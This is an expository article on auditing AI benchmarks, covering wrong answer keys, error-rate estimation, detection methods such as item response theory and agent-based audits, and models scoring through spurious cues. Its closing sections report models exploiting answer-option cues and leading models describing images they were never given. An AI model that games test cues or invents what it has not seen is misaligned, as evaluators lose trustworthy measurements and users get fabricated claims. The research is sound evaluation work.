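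The top systems on BIRD are one to three points apart. Zhou and colleagues calculate that with 37% of the annotations wrong, a gap of less than 5.09 points does not reliably show which of two systems is better. The leading system may be better than the next 20, but its lead over them is too small to confirm this. They cite an earlier audit of a smaller version of BIRD and another SQL benchmark, in which corrections moved systems by up to nine places.

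BIRD's error rate is slightly lower than FrontierMath's, so the number of errors does not explain why BIRD's rankings are less stable. The more likely explanation is m. The best reported scores on BIRD are above 80%. If 34% of the annotations behind those scores are wrong, then by the same calculation as for SWE-Bench Pro, a system scoring 80% must have matched at least 41% of the faulty ones. Some of these matches occur because a badly written query happens to return the right rows. In other cases, the system may have made the same mistake as the annotator. Both kinds of match count toward m, which is high enough to differ considerably between systems.

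### Correcting only the failures

Researchers often begin an audit with the items that a good model failed. This finds errors with little effort, but it leaves in place wrong answers that were marked correct, which biases the corrected score upwards. The review of short answers about images had the same problem.

Checking only the items a model failed can inflate its score. Model B from the earlier example gets about 904 marks on 1,000 items, 65 of which have wrong keys. About 888 of those marks come from sound items and 16 from matching wrong keys. Suppose B gave the right answer to the other 49 items with wrong keys. If auditors correct all 65 keys, B gains 49 marks and loses 16, and its score is 93.7%. If they check only the items it failed, B gains the 49 and keeps the 16, and its score is 95.3%. The difference of 1.6 points is em, the share of all items that B passed by matching a wrong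 key.

The choice of model also matters. On four of the six physics benchmarks that Ansari and colleagues examined, their physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. On the other two, the selection did not depend on the model's failures. The table gives percentage scores before and after correction.

| Benchmark | Questions reviewed | GPT-5.6-Sol | Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
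|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | GPT-5.6-Sol's failures | 26.5 → 90.2 | 39.5 → 87.6 | 46.5 → 89.9 |
| UGPhysics | GPT-5.6-Sol's failures | 83.0 → 92.1 | 78.3 → 87.8 | 86.5 → 90.9 |
| PRISM-Physics | GPT-5.6-Sol's failures | 13.0 → 94.6 | 7.5 → 84.8 | 11.3 → 87.8 |
| HLE-Physics | GPT-5.6-Sol's failures | 47.3 → 78.7 | 47.0 → 75.7 | 41.0 → 64.9 |
| CMT-Benchmark | All 50 | 61.0 → 87.2 | 53.5 → 85.2 | 50.5 → 78.1 |
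| CritPt | 56 of 70 | 32.3 → 87.5 | 28.6 → 78.2 | 17.7 → 54.6 |

After the correction, GPT-5.6-Sol went from last to first among the three models on PHYBench and from second to first on UGPhysics. On HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, it was level with Fable 5 before the correction and three points ahead afterwards. The order did not change on CMT-Benchmark or CritPt.

GPT-5.6-Sol may well be the best of the three at physics, since it led on CMT-Benchmark and CritPt both before and after the corrections. The jump on PHYBench is also largely due to the old grader, which rejected correct formulas. But the selection of questions for review favours GPT-5.6-Sol, because nobody reviewed a question if a wrong key marked Fable 5 wrong and GPT-5.6-Sol right. Ansari and colleagues chose the questions from one set of runs and calculated the scores from another, which removes the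 effect of luck in a single run. Even so, the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol repeatedly failed got more review than those the other models repeatedly failed.

The HLE-Physics result also shows how much a corrected score can depend on dropping questions. GPT-5.6-Sol averaged about 95.5 correct answers on the original 202 questions (47.3%) and about 91.2 on the 116 that remained (78.7%). The number of correct answers fell slightly, and nearly all of the rise in the score came from the smaller total. Dropping the questions is legitimate if they were broken, but the two percentages describe different tests.

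### Estimating the error rate

To estimate how many reference answers are wrong, auditors should check a random sample of all the items, including those that every model passes. If they find 12 errors in 200 items, the estimate is 6%. The sample could have been lucky or unlucky, so they should also report an interval. Wilson's formula works well for small percentages:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

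Here p is the share of errors in the sample, n is the number of items checked and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.06 and n = 200, the interval runs from about 3.5% to 10.2%. In the example with models A and B, the order flips at 4.8%, which falls inside this interval, so a sample of 200 would not settle whether the benchmark ranked them in the wrong order. With 48 errors in 800 items, the estimate is still 6%, but the interval narrows to between 4.6% and 7.9%.

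In the medical audit, no flag was upheld for any of the 60 questions that every model had answered correctly. By the same formula, the true error rate for such questions could still be as high as 6%, or about 87 of the 1,448.

Auditors can combine the two approaches by checking all the suspicious items and a random sample of the rest. Northcutt and colleagues did this for ImageNet in a follow-up, in which experts examined 1,000 images that the algorithm had not flagged, one from each category. They disputed 16% of the labels. Unflagged images made up 89% of the test set, so this result added about 14 percentage points to the original 6%, bringing the estimated share of questionable labels to nearly 20%. Not all of these labels are plainly wrong, since more than half of the newly disputed images showed two of the listed objects and had a label naming one of them.

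A random sample removes the bias from choosing suspicious items, but reviewers can still miss errors. Long before the 2026 audit, Epoch AI ordered second reviews of a random sample of FrontierMath problems and found that about one in 20 needed correction. The later audit found more than eight times as many. Its AI-assisted reviewers probably noticed mistakes that mathematicians had overlooked, perhaps because a typical problem takes an expert several hours to solve. Reviewers also differ in what they count as an error. For BIRD and its smaller version, the published error rates that Zhou and colleagues list range from 6.9% to 52.8%. An estimate is therefore of little use without a description of what the reviewers counted as an error and how much time they spent on each item.

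Corrections can miss errors. A review of BIRD's development set led to an updated version in November 2025, but that version still contained 47 of the 68 errors in Zhou and colleagues' sample.

### Keeping versions apart

A correction changes the test, so scores from before and after it are not directly comparable. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the main part of the benchmark's first version. Fable 5 later scored 87% on the main part of the second version. The 37-point difference reflects the change in the test as well as any difference between the models.

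The formula shows roughly how much of that leap could be due to the correction. Epoch AI changed or removed 128 of the 300 problems in the main part, or about 43%. If GPT-5.4 Pro had failed all the faulty problems, its 50% score would mean it had solved about 87% of the sound ones, the same as Fable 5's score on the second version. If it had passed a fifth of the faulty problems, the figure would be about 72%. These numbers are rough because the corrected problems may be harder or easier than the others. A proper comparison would require running both models on the second version.

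If the benchmark's maker kept the models' outputs, whether old results need a new run depends on what has changed.

| Change | What to do with old results |
|---|---|
| Corrected reference answer or grader | Grade the stored outputs again |
| Removed item | Recalculate the average |
| Reworded question | Run the models again on that item |
| New prompt, tools or time limit | Run the models again on everything |

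Epoch AI used two of these methods in January 2026, when it found faults in two of the 48 private problems in FrontierMath's hardest part. One fault was in the grader, so Epoch AI regraded the stored outputs. The other was in the question, so it reran that problem, but only with models whose overall score was above 10%. Lower-scoring models therefore had no chance to gain the roughly two percentage points the problem was worth. This slightly favoured the leaders, although such weak models were unlikely to solve the problem.

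Epoch AI gave the benchmark a new version number after these repairs. It had also done so in November 2025, when it raised the limit on models' text output tenfold. No problem or answer changed that time, but models had increasingly been reaching the old limit. Epoch AI reran only a selection of recent, high-performing models, so an older model's score may come from the stricter limit. To keep such results comparable, a leaderboard has to show the version next to every score and keep the old results available under their own label, as Epoch AI does with the first version of FrontierMath.

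## How label errors are found

Checking a whole benchmark by hand takes a lot of work. Fourteen experts reviewed 5,700 questions for MMLU-Redux and covered only about 40% of MMLU. Auditors therefore often start with a method that flags suspicious items, which people then check.

| Method | What it needs | Which items it flags |
|---|---|---|
| Confident learning | A classifier's probability for every label | Items that seem to fit another label better |
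| Response statistics | Right-or-wrong results from many models | Items that strong models fail unusually often |
| Model consensus | Answers from several strong models | Items on which the models agree with each other but not with the key |
| Auditing by AI agents | The benchmark's questions, code and tests | Items in which an agent finds a fault |

Each method can be judged, like a medical test, by its precision and sensitivity. Precision (also called positive predictive value) is the share of flagged items that are faulty, and sensitivity is the share of faulty items that the method flags. Precision is easier to measure because reviewers only have to check the flagged items. Measuring sensitivity requires knowing which faults the method missed.

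### Confident learning

Northcutt and colleagues used confident learning to find suspicious labels in their ten test sets. The method suits datasets in which many items share a few labels, such as photographs sorted into categories. It uses the existing labels and a classifier's probability for each label on each item. The classifier must not have trained on the items it scores, or it could repeat their labels. Researchers therefore split the data into parts and, for each part, train a classifier on all the others before using it on that part.

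Suppose a dataset has ten photographs, five labelled "mug" and five labelled "bowl". The table shows the probability a classifier assigns to each photograph's existing label.

| Existing label | Probability of that label |
|---|---|
| Mug | 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.15 |
| Bowl | 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.45, 0.10 |

The method first sets a threshold for each label by averaging the probabilities in its row. This gives 0.75 for "mug" and 0.50 for "bowl". The threshold for "bowl" is lower because this classifier is generally less sure about bowls.

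A photograph's likely label is the one whose probability reaches that label's threshold, or the most probable of these if several do. The last photograph labelled "mug" has a probability of 0.85 of being a bowl, so its likely label is "bowl". The last one labelled "bowl" has a probability of 0.90 of being a mug, so its likely label is "mug". Another photograph labelled "bowl" has probabilities of 0.45 for "bowl" and 0.55 for "mug". Neither reaches its threshold, so the method leaves the photograph out. A simpler rule that flagged every photograph whose given label was not the most probable one would have flagged this one too.

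The counts form a table of existing labels against likely ones:

| | Likely mug | Likely bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled mug | 4 | 1 |
| Labelled bowl | 1 | 3 |

Human reviewers check the two photographs whose existing and likely labels differ. The table also gives an estimate of the error rate. One "bowl" photograph is missing from the counts, so the method scales that row up from four photographs to five, which changes its counts from 1 and 3 to 1.25 and 3.75. Adding the counts where the labels differ gives an estimate of (1 + 1.25)/10, or 22.5%.

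In the ten test sets, crowd workers confirmed about half of the flagged labels (51% on average). The method also misses many errors. A classifier that has learned the labellers' mistakes gives the wrong label a high probability, so the method doesn't flag it. The follow-up on ImageNet found many disputed labels that the method had missed.

Confident learning does not suit multiple-choice exams such as MMLU. Its thresholds make sense only if items with the same label have something in common, and questions whose answer happens to be C do not.

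### Response statistics

Another approach compares the results of many models on the same test. Strong models should do better than weak ones on a sound item. If the reference answer is wrong, the pattern can reverse, because weak models sometimes guess that answer.

Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for human exams, describes both patterns with one formula. In the four-parameter version, the probability that a model earns the mark is

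P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, estimated from its results on the whole test. The other four numbers describe the item:

- b is the difficulty, the ability at which P is halfway between c and d.
- a is the discrimination, which sets how sharply P changes around that point.
- c is the guessing level, the probability for a very weak model.
- d is the ceiling, the probability for an extremely strong model.

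The table gives P for two four-option items with a = 2, b = 0 and c = 0.25.

| Ability | Sound key (d = 1) | Wrong key (d = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 29% | 24% |
| 0 | 63% | 13% |
| 1.5 | 96% | 1% |

Truong and colleagues start from the Rasch model, in which items differ only in difficulty. They show that it applies if an AI model's average score contains all the information the test gives about its ability. In that case, an AI model that gets one item right should be more likely to get any other right, so an item that correlates poorly or negatively with the rest is suspicious.

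The team ranked the items of nine benchmarks by their average correlation with the other items, and experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious ones from each. In the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 items (84%) had a clear fault. These faults included ambiguous questions and grading mistakes as well as wrong answer keys.

One flagged item, from the safety benchmark AIR-Bench, is meant to test whether a model will produce a negative stereotype. It asks, in heavy slang, for a graphic novel character who is a scheming South Asian "bird" and technology entrepreneur. Models that did not realise "bird" meant a woman wrote about actual birds and scored better than models that understood. A ThaiExam question asks how many nouns a passage contains. The correct answer, seven, was not among the options, probably because the software that read the exam paper mistook the Thai numeral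 seven for a three.

Earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions in GSM8K as invalid. Truong and colleagues used statistics to flag suspect questions, which helped an expert find 16 more. None of the three statistics they tried on GSM8K found every known fault, but the statistics worked better with more models and more varied ones. They recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

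### The IRT audit of May 2026

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used the full formula, running 114 models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks test whether a model can pick the best of several replies, and the other three contain multiple-choice science and mathematics questions.

They first estimated each model's ability from the 16,300 items on which better models generally did better, so that suspicious items would not distort the scale. They then fitted a curve to each item twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0, and compared the fits:

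Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

Here ℓ is the average log-likelihood, which is higher when the curve fits the models' results better, so a positive Δℓ means that the wrong-key curve fits better. Estimating the ceiling directly would be simpler, but it gives most items a ceiling of almost exactly 1, which leaves little to rank them by. The calculation can also converge to a poor solution. One mislabelled item got a ceiling of 0.73, which looks only mildly suspicious, although its Δℓ was positive.

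Among the 200 items with the highest Δℓ, 95% of those with a clear verdict were mislabelled. In one flagged item, the reply marked as best contained the claim that women take the lead in Japanese business meetings. Of all 874 items with a positive Δℓ, 81% were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the others. These figures imply that the method flags only a little over half of all items with either flaw.

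The verdicts came from GPT-5.4, which combined the judgments of several strong models. People reviewed only some of the top items and found that GPT-5.4 caught many faults but sometimes upheld a reference answer that was a matter of opinion. A larger problem is that GPT-5.4 may disagree with a reference answer for the same reasons as the strong models whose disagreement produced the flag. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel hardly changed the ranking of items, but this does not remove mistakes that it shares with other models. The 95% therefore measures how often a strong model agreed with the flag, and human experts might find a lower precision.

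Much of the benefit seems to come simply from using strong models. Ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models gave an answer different from the answer key had a precision of 91.5% in the top 200, while counting the disagreements of all models equally had a precision of 73.5%.

Precision in the top 100 also fell with fewer models, from 98% with all 114 to 97% with half of them, 85% with 15 and 71% with seven.

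IRT cannot distinguish a wrong key from a question with a very tempting wrong answer. If weak models guess and strong models all choose that tempting answer, the results look just like those for a wrong key. Land and Bikel therefore treat a high Δℓ as a reason to review an item, not to change its key.

The flagged items can also help identify models with suspicious results. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which developers use to score other models' replies, chose the stored answer on 78% of the flagged preference items, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have included the labels, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such benchmarks, but its results alone do not show which.

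### Model consensus

Land and Bikel had to leave out 1,685 items on which every ordinary language model gave the same answer, because such items can't be used to distinguish strong models from weak ones. Most of these items were easy. But when all the models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key may be wrong.

In a preprint of December 1, 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder measured how reliably models' agreement on a different answer indicates an error in the key, as reported in EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all twelve chose the same answer, and it differed from the key's.

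The researchers settled 63 of these cases, and the key was wrong in all of them. The models' shared answer was right in 61. Of the remaining two, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different option in the other. Even if the key were right in all six unresolved cases, the precision of unanimous disagreement would still be 91%.

One question asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when somebody in the US buys an entertainment system made in China. According to the answer key, both fall. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct, because the purchase adds as much to consumer spending as it takes from net exports.

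MMLU-Redux's reviewers had already found 34 of the 63 errors without seeing these models' answers, so the evidence for those 34 is especially strong. The other 29 were new.

However, the same comparison covered 85 wrong keys that MMLU-Redux had corrected, and the models unanimously disagreed with only those 34, so the method missed 60% of the known errors. A single dissenting model breaks unanimity. If each of twelve models independently had a 7% chance of dissenting on an item with a wrong key, all twelve would agree on only about 42% of such items. Auditors could catch more errors by requiring only ten votes out of twelve, but they would also flag more questions with correct keys.

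Precision depends heavily on the benchmark. For *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), researchers took 73 multiple-choice questions from statistics exams and reviewed each one that at most one model had answered correctly. They found two wrong answer keys, both in a high school exam. The other questions they reviewed were hard, depended on an image, or referred to another question.

### Auditing by AI agents

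The methods described so far can show that an item is odd but not what is wrong with it. An AI agent can read the question, run the code and look for the fault. OpenAI used agents this way in its review of SWE-Bench Pro. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a general tool called Auto Benchmark Audit and applies it to 168 benchmarks.

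One agent downloads the benchmark and arranges each task's instructions, files and tests in a standard format. A second agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7 in the main study, then checks each task for unclear or incomplete instructions, a computer environment that lacks something the task requires, and errors in the grader or reference answer. For each fault, it reports how serious the fault is, which file contains the evidence, why it matters and how to fix it. The second agent can inspect the task alone or also read records of earlier attempts by AI agents.

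The tool found a major fault, one that makes the task impossible to solve, in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks. The share ranged from 13.2% in mathematics benchmarks to 42.2% in safety benchmarks. People then checked samples of the findings. The "partly right" column also includes findings that were fully right.

| Findings checked | Number | Fully right | At least partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major faults in 12 prominent benchmarks | 56 | 73% | 91% |
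| Minor faults in the same benchmarks | 30 | 63% | 83% |
| Major faults in SWE-bench Verified, using records of attempts | 25 | 92% | 96% |

With only 56 findings in the sample, the 95% interval around the 73% runs from about 60% to 83%. If 73% held for the whole collection, the share of tasks with a real major fault would be nearer 19% than 25.7%, before counting any that the tool missed. (It could be somewhat higher, because many tasks had several findings and only one of them has to be right.)

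To estimate how much the tool misses, Wang and colleagues compared its findings with repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line skills, had made independently. The tool had fully identified 14 of the 21 faults, or 17 counting partial matches. This comparison is strong evidence because the maintainers did not choose the faults to suit the tool.

The tool's findings also depend on whether it can read records of attempts. When the team audited eight benchmarks with and without these records, only about half of the major faults found with them also appeared as major faults without them.

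Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. On DABstep, a data analysis benchmark, removing tasks with major or minor faults raised the average by about 12.8 points. Wang and colleagues report that rankings also changed, though higher averages are not evidence of that. Some of the rise could come from removing tasks that were merely hard, because an agent that reads failed attempts may be more likely to judge the task faulty. The team tested for this and concluded that the failures did not cause the extra findings the agent made when it read those attempts.

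### When models make the same mistakes

All of these methods rely on models to some extent, and agreement between models is strong evidence only if they make different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the first model accepts 10% of false claims and the second accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the share that both accept is only 0.5%. If the first model accepts every false claim that the second accepts, the share is 5%. With a correlation of 0.25, which the team measured for its models' written answers, the share is about 2.1%, roughly four times the rate for independent errors.

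Using models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models with small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a claim is true. With one type of classifier, the correlation between two models fell from 0.36 when they were from the same family to 0.26 when they were from different families. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. The models' accuracy mattered more. The team also cites a study in which a panel of nine leading models was equivalent to only about two independent votes.

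Models also tend to choose the same wrong answers on vision benchmarks. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) tested three models on MMStar, which has 1,500 questions about images. When two models were both marked wrong on a question, they had chosen the same option 64% to 74% of the time. After the researchers shuffled the answers between questions, the figure was 26% to 27%. Some of this agreement probably comes from wrong answer keys, since two models that both give the right answer are counted as making the same mistake when the key is wrong.

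On 134 MMStar questions, all the models whose answers the program could read chose the same option, and it differed from the answer key. Degtiarev and colleagues call these questions candidates for review and do not count them as errors. This caution is reasonable because they used only three models, two of them small.

Many models can choose the same wrong answer to a medical question. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that all twelve of their models missed 107 medical questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same wrong option. Claude Opus 5.5 found fault with only 65 of the 107 reference answers. So on at least 29 questions, eight or more models chose the same wrong option even though Claude found no fault with the reference answer.

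A single model can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-8B, answer each question in the medical benchmark MedQA eight times. All eight answers matched on 746 questions, and on 100 of those (13.4%) the answer was wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Repeated answers from one small model are much weaker evidence than agreement among twelve leading models. But auditors often repeat a question to measure a model's confidence, and this result is a good reason not to assume that a consistent answer is correct.

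The team also gave the model evidence against its unanimous answer. The model changed wrong answers more often than right ones (14% to 26.5% of the time, compared with 3.3% to 5.5%). Auditors could use such a test to decide what to review first, but the model kept most of its wrong answers.

Letting models discuss a question can make their agreement less informative. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026), consultation raised one model's share of unanimous votes on a set of medical questions from 72.3% to 94.9%. Its overall accuracy hardly changed, but the share of questions with a unanimous wrong answer rose from 14.6% to 25.9%. Auditors who use consensus should therefore collect each model's answer separately.

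These results do not contradict the 91% precision that Yue and Vance found on MMLU. Leading models rarely fail MMLU questions, so when all of them give a different answer from the key, a wrong key is usually the best explanation. On harder questions, which many models answer incorrectly, a shared mistake is a much more likely explanation, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a wrong key.

### Faults in the audits themselves

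Audit programs can also contain mistakes. Huang and colleagues compared the answer keys of repeated questions in another dataset and found 322 apparent conflicts. They had compared the answer letters, but the order of the options differed between copies. When they compared the text of the answers instead, they found only one real conflict.

An early version of Degtiarev and colleagues' program sometimes copied the stored answer into the record of a model's answer. This made models seem to agree with the key, so only 12 of the 134 unanimous conflicts showed up.

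Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, describe five types of fault from their own work. Their audit changed the wording or meaning of questions in five safety benchmarks to see whether two models' scores responded as they should. They were not looking for wrong labels, so their figures for those benchmarks do not apply to label audits, but several of the faults could occur in any audit program.

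1. Some edits never reached the model. For two benchmarks, one type of edit changed a field that the scoring program did not read, so the models saw the original questions every time.
2. The program that looked for answers in one model's text could read only 44% of them and counted the rest as wrong.
3. Some scoring rules did not match the benchmark. In a test of stereotypes, the program treated the stereotyped sentence as the correct one, so a model that strongly preferred stereotypes scored 0.99 and looked almost perfectly fair.
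4. The method for calculating error bars treated the original and edited versions of an item as unrelated.
5. A single formula covered tests with opposite aims. In some, a good model should change its answer when the meaning changes, and in others it should not.

One of the scoring faults appeared while Li and colleagues were repairing another problem. The new code looked for two words among the 50 most likely continuations of the text. Often neither was there, so the program defaulted to the more common label, and the results still looked plausible. They noticed the fault only when they examined the underlying probabilities. They recommend that auditors publish a list of every fault they find, with its effect on the results and whether a repair caused it.

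### What human reviewers still have to do

People have to settle cases where a model's judgment is in doubt. *Theoria* (2026), which presents a program for checking reasoning, includes nine problems from Humanity's Last Exam on which the program approved an answer that conflicted with the answer key. Four strong models voted on each dispute under two sets of conditions. They consistently rejected the key in two cases and supported it in one, and the other six remained unclear. More votes from similar models would probably not have helped. A specialist could work through each unclear problem or ask the person who wrote it.

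Models can still save reviewers time. Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 examine the first 100 GSM8K questions and explain what was wrong with each one it rejected, and 98% of its rejections were correct. Most of the faults were grading errors, which are quick to confirm once pointed out. A disputed diagnosis takes longer to check, and a model's fluent explanation could persuade a reviewer who has not worked out the answer first.

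*What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) describes a corrected version of LVBench, a set of questions about long videos. To keep the answer key from influencing them, the 34 annotators wrote their own answers and noted which part of the video supported them before seeing the key. The text of the correct answer changed on 313 of 1,530 questions (20%). Reviewers of flagged items could work the same way, giving their own answers before seeing the key or the models' answers.

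Mixing some unflagged items in with the flagged ones keeps reviewers from assuming that every item is faulty. Reviewing unflagged items is also necessary for estimating the error rate. Auditors can test the flagging program by deliberately changing a few correct answer keys and checking whether it flags those items.

Reviewers can find faults even in questions that every model answers correctly. For *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, experts reviewed 40 multiple-choice questions: the 20 that the fewest models had answered correctly and 20 that all 21 models had answered correctly. The experts removed two questions and sent 19 back for revision, so at least one of these 21 questions was one that every model had answered correctly.

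## How models score well by using spurious cues

Even a benchmark whose reference answers are all correct can reward shortcuts, where a model relies on a spurious cue instead of the intended ability. The way people build a dataset can make some feature of the items correlate with the answer. A model can then use that feature to predict the answer, drawing on its training or general knowledge. If the test set comes from the same source, it contains the same correlation, and the model gains points by using it.

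Let c be the cue, y the reference answer, D the dataset and U the situation in which people will use the model. The cue helps on the benchmark if

P_D(y | c) ≠ P_D(y)

which means that seeing the cue changes the probability of the answer. The score misleads if this relationship does not hold in use:

P_U(y | c) ≠ P_D(y | c)

If a model can correctly answer 60% of a set of four-option questions without the options and guesses at random on the rest, it scores 70%. If a cue in the options raises its success rate on those guesses from 25% to 50%, it scores 80%. In both cases, a user who asks the same questions without options will get the right answer only 60% of the time.

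### Habits of annotators

The classic example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. To build a dataset called SNLI, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption (the premise) and asked them to write three new sentences (the hypotheses): one definitely true given the caption, one possibly true and one definitely false. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock, the hypotheses were that there were at least three people on the dock (true), that she was selling the sticks to help provide for her family (possibly true), and that she was not taking money for any of them (false).

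Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without the captions needed to judge whether they follow. The classifier still chose the right label 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, it scored about 53%, compared with 35% for the most common label.

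The workers often wrote false sentences by adding "no" or "nobody", true ones by replacing a specific word with a vague one, and possible ones by adding a purpose or a reason. The possible sentences also tended to be longer. "Cat" became a sign of a false sentence, probably because many of the photos showed dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. They used "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true sentence about two dogs in a field, and both "animal" and "outdoors" became strong signs of a true sentence.

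These cues do not make any single label wrong, so a reviewer who checks items one at a time will not notice them. They show up only in word counts across the whole dataset.

Gururangan and colleagues also tested three leading models that saw both sentences. The best scored 86.5% overall, with 93.4% on the items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the others. The gap suggests that the model relied on the same cues as the classifier, although some items in the second group may have been harder.

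### Answering without the question

Multiple-choice questions have a similar weakness. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. They trained it on each benchmark's training set or, if there was none, on half of the test set, and scored it on items it had not trained on.

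| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question instead of four. A language model wrote the additional wrong options. Having more options should have made guessing much harder, but models that saw only the options, without the question, scored slightly higher than on MMLU. The machine-written options probably differ in style from the correct ones, which people wrote.

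Large models can answer some multiple-choice questions from the options alone, without special training. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, withheld the questions from twelve models, and all of them beat chance. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

Some cues are subtler than length, such as whether an option uses the wording of a law. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, studied 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for appeal court judges. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one is to perform "various everyday transactions". The correct option uses the Civil Code's wording, while "various" is not legal language, so somebody who knows the code could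 choose correctly without reading the question.

Simple rules hardly work on this exam. Always choosing A scores 28.9%, and choosing the longest option scores 27.8%. But Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38.3% when given only the answer options, without the questions. It was given each set of options in eight random orders and picked the correct option all eight times for 1,419 questions. Random guessing would do that for an expected 0.2 questions.

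The format of the options matters more than the subject. In LEXam, another law benchmark, the options refer to numbered statements in the question ("i and iii"), so they mean nothing without it. Models that saw only the options scored at chance.

Options can also help a model that does see the question. It can test each option in turn, or notice that its own answer is not on the list and try again. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured this benefit in 27 models. Their formula can be written as

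E = A_MC − (A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k)

Here A_MC is the accuracy with options, A_FT is the accuracy in free text and k is the number of options. The part in brackets is the score of a model that correctly answers the questions it can answer in free text and guesses the rest. On four-option questions, a model that scores 90% with options and 60% in free text has an E of 20 percentage points.

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with answer options than without. Some of this gap may come from models getting nearly the right answer and picking the closest option, without relying on spurious cues. Reasoning models did this on about 23% of the questions they answered correctly only with options.

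Accuracy fell by 31.3 points when Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options from medical questions in a comparison of twelve models. Spurious cues don't account for the whole drop, because the options also make a question more precise. Without them, a reasonable reply to a question about the best next step in treatment may differ from the reference answer. But the options also reduced the measured differences between models. The larger model from each developer led the smaller one by 10.1 points with options and 13.4 points without.

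### Answering without the image

Models can also answer many questions about images without seeing the images. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) removed the images from two sets of medical questions published by the journals NEJM and JAMA. GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA questions. These questions usually describe the patient as well, so a good doctor could answer some of them without the image.

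Researchers picked 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text without the images, such as "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, while random guessing would score 20%. Without the images, it may have used the answer options, how common each disease is, or its memory of the published questions.

In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) distinguish between shortcuts based on knowledge and shortcuts based on statistics. For example, a model can use its knowledge of refrigerators to estimate the height of one. Statistical shortcuts instead rely on patterns in a particular benchmark. In VSI-Bench, which asks about spaces and objects in videos, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench, another test of visual understanding, books are the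 closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that compare their distance with another object's, and a bookcase is never the closer object in 42 such questions.

The team then made 10,000 new training questions using VSI-Bench's templates but different scenes. Training a video model on them raised its VSI-Bench score by 20.4 points with the videos and 18.8 points without them. Most of the apparent progress in understanding space could therefore have come from learning what the answers usually are.

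In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model on the public training questions from ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 questions on chest X-rays. On the hidden test set, the model beat all the leading image models they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It would rank first on a leaderboard of these models even though it cannot read X-rays.

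Ordinary training does little to discourage such shortcuts in image models. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues that if the text predicts the answers well, a model that ignores the image can do almost as well in training as one that uses it. Training data also never contain questions with the image missing, so the model does not learn to report that the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues found that leading models often described images they had not been given.

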